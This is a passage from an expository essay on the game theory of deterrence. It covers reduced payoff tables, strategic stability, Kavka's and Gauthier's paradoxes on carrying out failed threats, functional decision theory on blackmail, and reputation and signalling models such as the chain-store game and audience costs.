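Swinkels and colleagues use such structures to define versions of subgame perfection and sequential equilibrium in the reduced table, and show that these are closely related to the originals. They do the same for forward induction, the idea that a player's earlier choices are evidence of what that player intends to do next.

The method's weakness is that it relies on ties, which can also arise by coincidence. The threat game would have the same table if the two sides really chose simultaneously, with nothing to gain or lose from being ready to retaliate in peacetime. The two cells under "refrain" would then tie only because the defender's payoff for toughness happened to be exactly zero. If that payoff were 0.01, "retaliate, refrain" would be an equilibrium in which both sides strictly prefer their choices, and it would also be proper.

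No small correction to the payoffs in the original tree could have this effect, because both cells come from the same end point and must change together. An analyst can therefore see from the tree, but not from the table, which errors in the payoffs are possible. This seems to be the best argument for keeping the tree, because nobody knows a government's payoffs exactly.

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger raise a related objection. They replace payoffs with a description of what happens, so ties can come only from the tree's structure. Their example has the same three moves as Zagare and Kilgour's Unilateral Deterrence Game, in which an attacker can back down or hold firm if its demand meets resistance.

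The attacker has four complete plans. Two of them start with no demand and always lead to the status quo, so the reduced table merges them:

| Attacker's plan | Defender would concede | Defender would resist |
|---|---|---|
| No demand | Status quo | Status quo |
| Demand, then back down | Concession | Retreat |
| Demand, then hold firm | Concession | War |

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger ask whether any tree with just four end points has exactly this as its full table. The attacker would have three plans, so it could have only one decision, because two decisions with two options each already give four plans. The defender could also have only one decision.

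If the attacker moved first, the defender could move after only one of the attacker's three options, because otherwise the tree would have more than four end points. Two of the attacker's plans would then have a fixed outcome, but only one row of the table does. If the defender moved first, one of its options would have to end the game with the same outcome whatever the attacker planned. No column of the table has a fixed outcome, so the tree doesn't exist.

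A tree comes close if the attacker chooses among all three plans at the start and the defender can't tell the two kinds of demand apart. That tree has five end points, because conceding to an attacker who would have backed down and conceding to one who would have held firm lead to different end points. It gives the same payoff table only if both sides are indifferent between those two concessions.

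This shows that a reduced table doesn't always contain enough information to rebuild a tree with the same possible histories. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that the table is enough to predict rational play. Someone who cares only about payoffs can accept the tree with five end points. The full table, which lists the attacker's four plans separately, also fits the original tree.

Merging plans can matter when players aren't fully rational. In a cognitive hierarchy model, level-0 players choose at random, and higher-level players respond to what they believe lower-level players will do. Battigalli (2026), in *Reduced strategies and cognitive hierarchies in the extensive and normal form*, gives an example in which player 1 can take a payoff of 2 or pass to player 2. If player 1 passes, player 2 chooses between *c* and *d*, and after *c* chooses between *a* and *b*. Player 1 then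 gets 7 if player 2 chooses *c* and *a*, and nothing otherwise.

In the full table, player 2 has four plans, so a level-0 player chooses *c* and then *a* with probability 1/4. Passing is then worth 7/4, so a level-1 player 1 takes the 2. The reduced table merges the two plans that start with *d*. Choosing at random among the remaining three plans makes passing worth 7/3, so the level-1 player passes. Battigalli shows that the model gives the same predictions for all games with the same full table, so the change in prediction here comes from merging the plans, not from converting the tree to a table.

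### Strategic stability

Kohlberg and Mertens wanted a solution that respects both backward induction and the table. Besides backward induction and invariance, they required iterated dominance, meaning that the solution should survive the repeated deletion of dominated strategies. No solution that always picks a single outcome can do this, as a small game from Hillas and Kohlberg shows:

| Player 1 | Left | Right |
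|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Top strictly dominates both other rows. If an analyst deletes the bottom row first, left weakly dominates right for player 2, and the outcome is (2, 0). If the analyst deletes the middle row first, right dominates left, and the outcome is (1, 0).

Kohlberg and Mertens therefore let a solution be a set of equilibria. A disturbance of the game forces players to use every strategy with at least some tiny probability. For every slightly disturbed version, a stable set must contain an equilibrium close to one of that version's equilibria. The set must also be as small as possible. In the threat game, if a disturbance makes the attacker attack occasionally, the defender concedes, and the attacker then wants to attack all the time. This disturbed game has no equilibrium close to one with an empty threat, so the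 only stable prediction is "concede, attack".

Govindan and Wilson (2025) point out in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* that a stable set in the 1986 sense need not contain a backward-induction equilibrium. Mertens's later, more demanding definition fixes this problem.

Both definitions look technical, and it is hard to see why a rational player should care about disturbances to the game, so Govindan and Wilson start from three axioms. The axiom of backward induction requires every solution to contain a quasi-perfect equilibrium of any tree with the given table. The other two require that adding irrelevant strategies or players leave the solutions unchanged. Govindan and Wilson compare these two to the rule in decision theory that a choice shouldn't depend on how it is framed.

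It is hard to say which additions are irrelevant. Suppose player 1 has only one possible action and player 2 gets a payoff of 2 from either left or right, so both choices are reasonable. Then suppose player 1 gains a second action that it would never take. If player 1 did take it, player 2 would get 1 from left and 0 from right, so a cautious player 2 now has a reason to choose left.

Govindan and Wilson's remedy is to count a dominated strategy as irrelevant only if the original players' beliefs and preferences in the enlarged game match ones they could have had in the original game. The extra action would qualify if player 2 got a payoff of 2 from either choice against it.

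They prove that any solution satisfying the axioms must pick a stable outcome in Mertens's sense. The theorem holds for any finite number of players, provided the players remember what they knew and did, and for almost all payoffs at the end points of a tree. They would have preferred sequential equilibrium in the first axiom, but their proof needs quasi-perfect equilibrium. The two coincide for almost all payoffs, so the difference probably matters little in practice.

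The theorem makes the disagreement with Selten more precise. Someone who accepts backward induction but rejects stability must reject at least one of the other axioms, and so must think that an irrelevant strategy or player can change what is rational. Selten's followers can still take that position, and they might begin their case with the threat game that has a superfluous move.

### The size of the table

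Even if the table is enough in principle, it may be too large to use. A player with *n* decision points and two options at each has 2ⁿ complete plans. Merging equivalent plans sometimes shrinks this number. Battigalli notes that merging leaves each side with only *n* + 1 plans in an escalation ladder where each side has *n* chances to stop or continue, and stopping ends the game. With 20 chances, each side has 21 plans instead of 1,048,576.

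Merging does not help if the defender must prepare for many different attacks. Suppose the attacker can refrain or choose among 20 kinds of incursion, and the defender sees which one has occurred before conceding or retaliating. Every combination of responses is a different plan, so the reduced table still has 1,048,576 rows and about 22 million cells. The tree has only 62 points, including its 41 end points.

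von Stengel (1996), in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, avoids the problem with a third description, the sequence form. It lists the sequences of choices that a player can make on the way to each point in the tree, instead of the player's complete plans. The defender facing 20 kinds of incursion has 41 sequences, one for having made no choice yet and two for each kind of incursion. The number of sequences grows in line with the tree, while the number of plans can grow exponentially.

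The sequence form assigns a probability to each sequence of moves instead of each whole plan. If an attacker makes a demand with probability 0.4 and would then hold firm three-quarters of the time, "demand, hold firm" has probability 0.3 and "demand, back down" has probability 0.1. These must add up to the 0.4 for "demand". Such constraints are all linear, so a computer can solve a zero-sum game as a linear program whose size is proportional to that of the tree.

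Von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman's *Computing Normal Form Perfect Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games* gives an algorithm for two-player games that aren't zero-sum, which follows a path from a starting point to an equilibrium. In the paper's experiments, only the sequence form could handle the larger games. The reduced table was far too big, even though its size in the test games grew exponentially only with the square root of the number of points in the tree.

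The sequence form can leave out some of the behaviour that matters for threats. If the attacker never makes a demand, "demand, hold firm" and "demand, back down" both have probability zero, so we can't tell what the attacker would do after a demand. The algorithm partly solves this problem, because the equilibrium it finds is perfect in the normal form if it starts from strategies that give every option some probability.

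In two-player games, however, that guarantee rules out only weakly dominated strategies, including dominated mixed strategies. An equilibrium can pass this test and still rest on an empty threat, as in the earlier game where retaliation would make sense only against an attacker who foolishly pressed on. An analyst who solves a large deterrence model this way should therefore check the tree for what each side would do if the threat failed.

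## Is it rational to carry out a threat that has failed?

Backward induction rules out retaliation in the threat game because a defender under attack compares only the payoffs it can still get, −1 for conceding and −1000 for retaliating. But if the attacker can tell what the defender intends, a defender that firmly plans to retaliate gets 0 because it isn't attacked, while one that plans to concede gets −1. If being rational means choosing the best plan and sticking to it, a rational defender might have to retaliate if attacked.

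The choice between a table and a tree depends partly on whether one judges whole plans or each act when it is due. A table lists the plans and their payoffs, which is enough to judge whole plans. Judging each act also requires knowing what the player can still affect at that point, which a tree shows directly.

### Kavka's paradoxes

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a nation that can reliably prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It can't safely bluff, because its rival would probably learn the truth through leaks or spies. Kavka calls this a Special Deterrent Situation and gives it four conditions:

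- The defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence.
- That intention would very likely prevent the offence.
- Both the offence and the retaliation would do great harm, and the retaliation would not do much more than the offence.
- If the offence happened anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

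Kavka argues that in this situation it is right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. This contradicts the common principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. The principle usually holds because an intention matters mainly through the act it leads to. But a deterrent intention affects other people even if the act never happens, and when deterrence succeeds, it prevents the circumstances in which the defender would act.

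A second paradox is that a rational and morally good defender can't form this intention. It knows that it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, and a rational agent can't intend to act against reasons that it regards as conclusive. A vengeful defender could form the intention, so Kavka concludes that it could be right for a good defender to corrupt itself, perhaps through a re-education programme that makes it vengeful. This resembles handing the decision to someone more willing to retaliate, except that the defender hands it to its own future self.

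According to Kavka, the trouble arises because a deliberately formed intention both completes the act of forming it and begins the act of carrying it out. Usually both acts serve the same ends, but in these cases only forming the intention serves them. Kavka expected few real situations to meet all four conditions, since bluffing is usually a promising option.

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, showed that the problem doesn't depend on threats or morality. A billionaire offers someone $1 million for intending, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks for the intention, and the money arrives in the morning. The person doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, but the contract forbids hypnosis and any arrangement that would create a separate reason to drink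 it.

By the afternoon, drinking the toxin can only make the person ill. They know this at midnight, so they expect not to drink it and can't intend to. Kavka concludes that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as evidence limits what we can believe. If that's right, the defender in the threat game can't simply decide to intend retaliation, so even an attacker who could see the defender's intentions would have no reason to fear it.

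### Gauthier's argument and Lewis's reply

In 1984 the philosopher David Gauthier used the same link between intentions and acts to reach the opposite conclusion. As MacIntosh (1991) reconstructs the argument in *Retaliation Rationalized*, intending to retaliate is rational if it gives the best expected result, and nobody can rationally intend an irrational act. Retaliating must therefore be rational too, as long as nothing has changed except that the threat has failed, a possibility the defender had allowed for.

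Suppose a sincere threat in the threat game fails with probability *f*. The defender's expected payoff is −1000*f* if it makes the threat and −1 if it doesn't, so the threat is worthwhile when *f* is below 1/1000. If the defender correctly puts *f* at 1/2000 and the attack comes anyway, Gauthier's argument implies that it should retaliate and take the loss of 1000. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour think this reasoning makes sense only if an earlier commitment guarantees that the defender will carry out its threat.

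Gauthier argued that nobody could consistently accept a deterrent policy while rejecting the acts it requires. David Lewis replied in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984) that it can be rational to form the intention to retaliate and irrational to act on it. He saw no inconsistency, because forming the intention and later retaliating are different acts. If deterrence fails, an intention that the defender was right to form may cause it to retaliate when it shouldn't.

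The dispute involves three claims that can't all be true:

- It can be rational to intend to retaliate when retaliating would only add harm.
- It is irrational to retaliate when retaliating would only add harm.
- An intention is rational only if it would be rational to carry it out.

Gauthier rejects the claim that such retaliation is irrational, while Lewis rejects the link between the rationality of an intention and that of the act. According to MacIntosh, Mark Vorobej accepts the link but denies that the intention is rational. Vorobej points out that once the attack has come, the best disposition is not to retaliate. So even someone who judges acts by the dispositions behind them should not retaliate, and therefore can't rationally intend to.

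MacIntosh reports Gauthier's answer that rejecting retaliation because deterrence has failed counts the possibility of failure twice, since the defender already considered it when forming the intention to retaliate. But the disposition to retaliate, which might have prevented the attack, can no longer do so once the attack has happened.

Lewis considers one more argument for Gauthier's view. To form a real intention to retaliate, the defender may have to give itself a desire to retaliate, which retaliating would then satisfy. Lewis replies that this makes retaliation rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire conflicts with everything else the defender wants.

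An example in Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) supports Lewis. A robber says he will start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so the robber can see that threatening him is pointless. Taking the drug is rational, but while he is insane the man burns his own manuscripts and beats his children, which does no good because the robber already knows what the drug does. If acts were rational whenever they came from a disposition it was rational to acquire, these acts would be rational. That is hard to believe, so the inference from a rational intention to a rational act needs at least some restriction.

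Lewis thought the puzzle had little to do with American nuclear policy, and he called the nuclear version "completely bogus". The puzzle arises only if retaliating would serve no purpose and the defender can't do as well by pretending that it would retaliate, making retaliation automatic or leaving the enemy uncertain.

### Gauthier's later view

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew his defence of deterrence but kept his view that plans can give reasons for acting. He compared threats with assurances. Suppose two farmers would both gain by helping each other with the harvest. The one whose crops ripen first sincerely assures the other that he will return the help, and the other helps him. Returning the help then leaves him worse off than not returning it, but still better off than if he had given no assurance and harvested alone.

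Gauthier therefore proposed that it is rational to carry out a commitment if doing so leaves one better off than if one had never made it. By this test it is rational to drink the toxin, because $1 million and a day of illness are better than neither. Carrying out a failed threat doesn't pass the test, because the defender gets −1000 by retaliating and would have got −1 by making no threat.

One could object that a defender who took a good gamble and lost has made no mistake in reasoning. Gauthier accepts that the threat may have been reasonable when the defender made it, but he argues that the defender has since learned that it made things worse and would be ignoring this by retaliating.

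He does allow for policies of making threats. A firm that always retaliates against price cuts may lose by retaliating this time but still be better off than if it had never had the policy. If Bonanno's monopolist faced a series of rivals, it would lose $2 million in each price war compared with sharing the market and gain $3 million from each rival the policy deterred, so one success would more than make up for one failure.

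In the threat game, however, the defender gains 1 from each attack it deters and loses 999 each time it retaliates, so the policy would have to deter more than 999 attacks for every one it punished to produce a net gain. Gauthier excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, where the defender would lose more by carrying out the threat than it could gain from the whole policy. That exclusion covers the kind of nuclear retaliation that started the debate.

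### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen developed a general theory of sticking to plans in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), which Gauthier calls groundbreaking. McClennen's resolute chooser adopts the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if another act, considered by itself, would look better later. A sophisticated chooser instead applies backward induction to its own choices, predicting what it will want to do later and picking the best plan that it would actually follow.

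Resolute choice fits the principle that a person should choose the same thing whether they decide in advance or step by step. In the toxin case, someone who could irrevocably commit to drinking would do so, since that would earn them the million. According to this principle, they should also drink if they remain free to change their mind.

The principle of resolute choice differs from the formal claim that a payoff table contains everything that matters about a game. Theorists who accept that claim can still conclude that the defender should concede, because they compare the defender's plans while holding the attacker's choice fixed. Resolute choice favours retaliation only if the attacker's choice depends on what the defender plans.

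The main objection to resolute choice is based on separability, the condition that a decision should depend only on what can still happen. A defender that was attacked without having made a threat would concede, and a defender whose threat has failed faces the same payoffs. It is hard to see why having once hoped to deter the attack should make retaliation a better choice.

McClennen argues on pragmatic grounds that people who accept separability do worse by their own standards. This argument is persuasive in the toxin case, where the resolute person ends the day ill but a million dollars richer. It is less persuasive for deterrence, because a resolute defender must retaliate only after its plan has failed. The plan may still have been the best on average, but Lewis could accept that too.

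### Functional decision theory and blackmail

A related idea in decision theory is policy selection, in which an agent chooses a rule for what to do after each possible observation. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) traces it to Gauthier's 1994 work, although by then Gauthier no longer thought that an earlier plan should always settle a later choice. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) applies this kind of reasoning to blackmail. In that theory, an agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure gave each possible answer, including how that answer would affect anyone who had predicted it.

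In their example, a blackmailer can start a computer program that will publish information damaging to both her and her victim, costing each of them $1 million, unless the victim pays her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and her predictions are always correct. A victim who considers only the effects of paying now would pay, because $1,000 is less than $1 million.

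Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, reasons that if her decision procedure led her to refuse, the blackmailer would have foreseen this and left her alone. She would therefore refuse, so she never receives the demand. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that she may seem to be ignoring the letter in her hand, but reply that agents who would pay in that situation are tempting targets and lose more overall.

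The attacker in the threat game is like the blackmailer if it attacks only when it predicts that the defender will concede. With perfect prediction, a policy of retaliating gives the defender 0 and a policy of conceding gives it −1. But if the attacker's prediction is wrong with probability *e*, the expected payoffs are −1000*e* and −(1 − *e*), so retaliating is the better policy only if *e* is below 1/1001. Fiona's policy has the same threshold, because refusing is a thousand times as bad for her as paying. With an error rate of 1 per cent, a defender choosing between these policies should plan to concede.

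Parfit's objection to Gauthier also applies to this reasoning. In his example, two people are alone on a desert island, and one keeps threatening to explode a bomb to enslave the other. The threatened man makes himself ignore threats, because that is his best chance of staying free. Then, in a lapse, the bomber threatens to kill them both unless the man hands over a coconut. Rescuers have just landed, so the man would soon be free if he gave in. Parfit argues that the man may have had good reason to become someone who ignores threats, but that it would be irrational to die rather than hand over a coconut.

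A defender of functional decision theory can reply that such lapses are rare enough for the policy to be worthwhile. That justifies having the policy, but Gauthier and Lewis disagreed about whether it also justifies the refusal. The objection is weaker against Fiona when prediction is perfect, because the blackmailer then never sends a letter to someone who would refuse.

### When an opponent does something irrational

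Lewis accepts the conclusion of backward induction about the defender's last decision. Other critics doubt backward induction itself, because it assumes that players will continue to trust each other's rationality whatever has happened.

Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, begins with a two-move game. The first player can take a sure sum or let an anonymous stranger decide. The stranger can then either leave both players with nothing or take $1 and give the first player $1 million. By backward induction, the first player should turn down any sure sum below $1 million. But most people Rosenthal asked said they would settle for less, even after he told them the stranger was very sensible. He concludes that players should assign a probability to each move others might make.

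Rosenthal's point doesn't make retaliation rational, so the threat in the threat game is still empty. But it weakens the prediction that an attack will come, because the attacker will hold back if it believes there is even about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the defender is irrational.

In a longer game, players may also have to respond to a move that no rational opponent would have made, as the defender might in Zagare and Kilgour's Unilateral Deterrence Game. Ken Binmore argued that the assumption of rationality alone isn't enough to predict what a player will do after an irrational move. Philip Reny showed that in most longer trees, players can't maintain a shared belief in each other's rationality at every point.

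Hillas and Kohlberg describe a result by Elchanan Ben-Porath that applies to almost all game trees in which players see every earlier move. It assumes only that the players share a certainty of each other's rationality at the start. Under this assumption, the plans that remain possible are those left after deleting weakly dominated plans once and then strictly dominated plans repeatedly.

In the threat game, this gives the same answer as backward induction, so rejecting the empty threat doesn't depend on what the players would believe after an unexpected move.

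The result is different in the earlier three-move game, where the defender could retaliate or give way, and the attacker could then settle for its gains or press on, harming both sides. The first round of deletion removes only the attacker's plan to press on. If the attacker refrains, the defender gets 5 from either of its plans, so neither plan strictly dominates the other and deletion stops. The defender's threat to retaliate can still deter, because a defender surprised by an attack may fear that the attacker will press on.

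In a long game, small doubts about how players will choose can grow. Rosenthal describes a game in which two players take turns to stop or pass, and backward induction implies that the first player should stop at once. He assumes that a player is more likely to choose the better option when it is better by a larger amount. With his numbers, the chance of passing is 10 per cent at the last move, 22 per cent at the move before it and about 36 per cent at the move before that. Passing becomes certain as the calculation moves back towards the start.

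In Selten's chain-store game, a store with branches in 20 towns tries to deter rivals from entering its markets. In each town in turn, one rival decides whether to enter. If the rival stays out, the store gets 5 and the rival gets 1. If the rival enters, both get 2 when the store cooperates and 0 when it starts a price war. By backward induction, every rival enters and the store never fights.

Rosenthal argues that doubts of this kind would keep most of the rivals out. He leaves out the details, and the argument seems to need the further assumption that seeing a price war makes later rivals expect more of them. Otherwise, fighting in one town would not affect entry in the next. If rivals learn this way, the store can quickly recover the cost of an early price war, because it loses 2 by fighting and gains 3 from each later rival it keeps out. In the first town, 19 rivals are still to come,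 and deterring one would be enough. In the last town, none are left to deter, so a price war costs the store 2 and gains it nothing. The case against empty threats is therefore as strong there as in the two-move game, but it is a poor guide to what will happen in the first town.

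## What if the attacker does not know whether the defender would fight?

In the threat game, the attacker knows exactly how much retaliation would hurt the defender, so it can tell that the threat is empty. Real attackers rarely know this much. A government may care much more or much less about a distant island than its enemies think.

The attacker may not have seen a move, such as the installation of an automatic retaliation system. Game theorists call this imperfect information and show it in a game tree with an information set. The attacker may also not know the defender's payoffs, and so not know which game it is playing, which is called incomplete information. An analyst can show this in a tree too, by treating the unknown payoffs as an unseen move, as Harsanyi did in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players* (1967), although Vonk and colleagues write that extensive-form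 games can't account for incomplete information.

In Harsanyi's method, a fictitious player called Nature moves first and draws a type for each player. A player's type is what that player knows privately. In models of deterrence, it is usually the defender's resolve, meaning its willingness to fight when challenged. Each player sees its own type but knows only the probabilities of the others' types. These are called Bayesian games.

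A strategy must now specify what every type of a player would do, even though only one type exists. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), like Bonanno, suggest in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that a strategy can be read as the other players' beliefs about what each type would do. An attacker that doesn't know which type of defender it faces must consider what each type would do.

### A table with types

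Suppose the attacker gains 1 if the defender yields and loses 4 if it fights. The defender may be irresolute or resolute, and war costs it 3 in either case:

| | No attack | Attack, defender yields | Attack, defender fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| Irresolute defender | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Resolute defender | 0 | −5 | −3 |

An irresolute defender yields if attacked, and a resolute one fights. If the attacker thinks the defender is resolute with probability *μ*, its expected payoff from attacking is (1 − *μ*) − 4*μ*, or 1 − 5*μ*. It therefore attacks when *μ* is below 1/5.

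*μ* is the chance that the defender really wants to fight, so this threshold doesn't depend on an empty threat, unlike the similar one in the threat game.

We can put this game in a payoff table by averaging over the types. With a 1/10 chance that the defender is resolute, the expected payoffs, defender's first, are:

| Defender's plan | Attacker attacks | Attacker refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Fight only if resolute | −1.2, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
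| Fight whatever its type | −3, −4 | 0, 0 |
| Yield whatever its type | −1.4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Fight only if irresolute | −3.2, −3.5 | 0, 0 |

In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each type of each player does as well as it can, given the probabilities of the other players' types and what those types would do. It is such an equilibrium for the defender to plan to fight whatever its type and for the attacker to refrain, so an equilibrium of the table with types can still rest on an empty threat. But "fight only if resolute" weakly dominates the defender's other plans, and once the analyst deletes those plans, the attacker attacks. If the chance of a resolute defender were 3/10, the attacker would expect −0.5 from attacking and would refrain.

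The table is enough here because the attacker learns nothing about the defender before choosing, and the defender already knows its own payoffs. It is also enough if both sides must act without seeing the other's move.

The attacker may also be unsure how the defender will reach a decision. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, considers a coalition of states that votes on whether to retaliate. Suppose each of four members would independently vote to retaliate with probability 0.6. If the vote must be unanimous, the chance of retaliation is 13 per cent, so the attacker in our example attacks. If three votes are enough, the chance is 48 per cent, so it refrains. The looser rule also makes a mistaken strike more likely. If each member has a 0.1 probability of voting to retaliate after a false alarm, the chance of a mistaken strike rises from 1 in 10,000 to 37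 in 10,000.

### Probes and signals

A table with types is no longer enough if the attacker can learn something before it decides. When the chance of a resolute defender is 3/10, the table predicts no attack. But suppose the attacker can first send a few aircraft through the defender's airspace, losing almost nothing by doing so. If only a resolute defender would chase them off, the attacker sends the aircraft and then attacks whenever nobody responds, so deterrence fails 70 per cent of the time.

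But an irresolute defender might also chase off the probing forces. It loses 1 if the attacker finds out that it is irresolute, so it will put up a show of resistance if doing so lowers its payoff by less than 1. The attacker then learns nothing from its probe.

The defender can also act first, for instance by mobilising troops, which lowers its payoff by *c* whatever happens next. Nature draws the defender's type, and the defender learns it and decides whether to mobilise. The attacker sees whether the defender has mobilised, but not its type, and decides whether to attack. If it attacks, the defender decides whether to fight.

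The usual solution for such a tree is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Like a sequential equilibrium, it consists of strategies and beliefs. Whenever a player moves, their strategy must be the best one for the rest of the game, given their beliefs and the other player's strategy. The beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, wherever the rule applies. Sequential equilibrium is stricter about what a player may believe after a move that the strategies rule out.

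Suppose that only a resolute defender mobilises. The attacker then believes that a defender that mobilises is certainly resolute and leaves it alone, and it attacks a defender that doesn't. For this to be an equilibrium, neither type must want to copy the other:

| Defender | Payoff from mobilising | Payoff from not mobilising | Mobilises if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irresolute | −*c* | −1 | *c* is below 1 |
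| Resolute | −*c* | −3 | *c* is below 3 |

A signal that reduces the defender's payoff by between 1 and 3 therefore separates the types. The resolute defender sends it to avoid a war that would reduce its payoff by 3, while the irresolute defender loses less by yielding than by sending it.

Mobilising still gives the attacker some information when *c* is lower. Suppose *c* is 0.5 and the chance of a resolute defender is 1/10. In equilibrium, a resolute defender always mobilises and an irresolute one mobilises 4/9 of the time. By Bayes' rule, the attacker then puts the chance that a mobilised defender is resolute at exactly 1/5, so it is willing to randomise. It attacks half the time, which leaves the irresolute defender indifferent between bluffing and not. War breaks out with probability 1/20, compared with 1/10 if the defender has no way to signal.

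There is also an equilibrium in which neither type of defender mobilises and the attacker would attack even if one did. Because mobilisation never happens in this equilibrium, Bayes' rule does not restrict what the attacker would believe after seeing it, so the attacker can assume the defender is bluffing. This assumption is hard to defend when *c* is 2. An irresolute defender would lose at least 2 by mobilising and only 1 by yielding, so it could never gain from mobilising, while a resolute defender could.

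Signals can also make a defender worse off. With a 3/10 chance that the defender is resolute, the attacker would stay away if the defender could not signal. But if the attacker expects resolute defenders to mobilise, it will treat a defender that does not mobilise as irresolute and attack it. A resolute defender then has to pay for a mobilisation it would not otherwise have needed, and an irresolute one is no longer protected by the attacker's uncertainty.

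Reading silence as weakness can also be a mistake. In Slantchev's model, a strong side may pretend to be weak because surprise would help it if war came.

### The chain-store paradox

An attacker can also learn from how a defender behaved in earlier crises. In Selten's chain-store game, however, backward induction rules out the seemingly natural strategy of starting a price war early to frighten off later rivals. The store won't fight in the last of the 20 towns whatever has happened before, so a price war in the nineteenth would not deter the last rival, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. Milgrom and Roberts point out that even a rival who had watched the store fight every earlier entrant would expect it not to fight.

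In *The Chain Store Paradox*, a working paper published as an article in 1978, Selten (1974) called this disagreement between theory and plausible behaviour disturbing. He looked for an explanation in the limits of human rationality. Two papers from 1982 gave a different explanation, in which the players are rational but the rivals are slightly unsure about the store.

In the version in Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), the rivals think there is a small probability *p* that the store is tough, meaning it gains from price wars. An ordinary store still loses 2 by fighting and gains 3 from each rival it keeps out. With Selten's payoffs, a rival gains 1 by entering if the store tolerates it and loses 1 if the store fights, so it enters when the chance of a fight is below 1/2.

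An ordinary store never fights in the last town, so the last rival stays out only if it thinks the store is tough with a probability above 1/2. Suppose the probability is *p*, below 1/2, when the rival in the second-last town decides whether to enter. If an ordinary store always tolerated entry there, the last rival would take a price war as proof that the store is tough and stay out, so an ordinary store would want to fight. If an ordinary store always fought, a price war would leave the last rival's belief at *p*, too low to keep it out, so the store would gain nothing by fighting. In equilibrium, an ordinary store fights just often enough for a price war to raise the last rival's belief to exactly 1/2. By Bayes' rule, the total chance of a price war is then 2*p*, so the rival in the second-last town stays out if *p* is above 1/4.

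Each additional town halves the threshold, so with *n* towns left, a rival stays out if *p* is above (1/2)ⁿ. When *p* is 1/1000, rivals stay out as long as at least ten towns remain. In Selten's game, the first 11 rivals stay out, and the store would certainly fight any of the first ten if they entered. The twelfth rival enters, and an ordinary store fights about a quarter of the time. If the store fights, the next rival's belief that the store is tough rises from 1/1000 to 1/256.

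In some other equilibria, the rivals take a price war as a sign that the store is less likely to be tough. Kreps and Wilson exclude such beliefs as implausible and show that the course of play is then unique for almost all values of *p*.

In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the rivals have a different doubt. Every store would lose money by fighting in any single town, but the rivals think there is a slight chance that the store follows a fixed rule of always fighting or always sharing the market. The outcome is much the same. Reputation can work even if every rival knows that the store would lose by fighting, provided the rivals aren't sure that the others know it. Backward induction in this game requires the payoffs to be common knowledge, which they hardly ever are among governments. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the payoffs, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on.

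Kreps and Wilson mention a variation that replaces each town's small tree with a two-by-two table in which the store and the rival choose simultaneously. An ordinary store would always do better in that table by not fighting, yet over a long series of towns the equilibrium is almost the same as before. So the order of moves within each encounter matters little here, but the model must still record the order of the encounters and what later rivals see of the earlier ones.

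Reputation is less reliable when both sides have one to protect. Kreps and Wilson also study a single rival that can enter repeatedly and might itself be tough. Two ordinary players may then fight for a long time, each hoping the other will give in first. This seems closer to a rivalry between two states than the example of the 20 towns does.

This explanation can account for too many outcomes. Kreps and Wilson suspect that an analyst can get almost any result by choosing the small doubt cleverly, and they say that game theory offers no help in choosing it. A rival that suspected the store of preferring peace would behave very differently from one that suspected it of enjoying price wars. Applying the model to a real defender therefore requires evidence about what its enemies actually suspect.

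### Sunk costs or tied hands

Mobilising troops costs money whether or not an attack comes. A leader can instead make a public threat and face a political penalty at home if they back down, which political scientists call an audience cost. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) compares the first method, called sinking costs, with the second, called tying hands. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

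We can reproduce this result by assuming that one attacker in ten always attacks. The others have the same payoffs as before, and the chance of a resolute defender is again 1/10. The smallest sunk cost that separates the types is now 0.9, because an irresolute defender that bluffed would still be attacked one time in ten. An audience cost above 2 makes even an irresolute defender prefer fighting to yielding, so both types tie their hands.

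| Method | Resolute defender | Irresolute defender | Average | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal available | −3 | −1 | −1.2 | 10% |
| Sunk cost of 0.9 | −1.2 | −1 | −1.02 | 1% |
| Audience cost above 2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 10% |

A defender that ties its hands deters every attacker that can be deterred, and it loses nothing by doing so unless one of the others attacks. If that happens, a defender that would have preferred to yield has to fight.

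Tying hands doesn't always have this drawback. If half of all attackers would attack regardless, an irresolute defender that bound itself would expect to lose 1.5, so it would rather yield and lose 1. Only resolute defenders would then tie their hands, and war would be no more likely than with sunk costs.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. He admits that this is puzzling, since some real leaders seem to bluff. One possible reason is that real signals mix the two kinds. Slantchev (2005) argues in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that a state pays for mobilisation whether or not war follows, but mobilising also improves its chances in a war, and that bluffing becomes possible in a model that includes both effects. Pure sunk costs may be rare in any case. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) reviewed the examples in the mainstream literature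 and found almost none that were clear-cut.

### Choosing the signal before knowing one's own resolve

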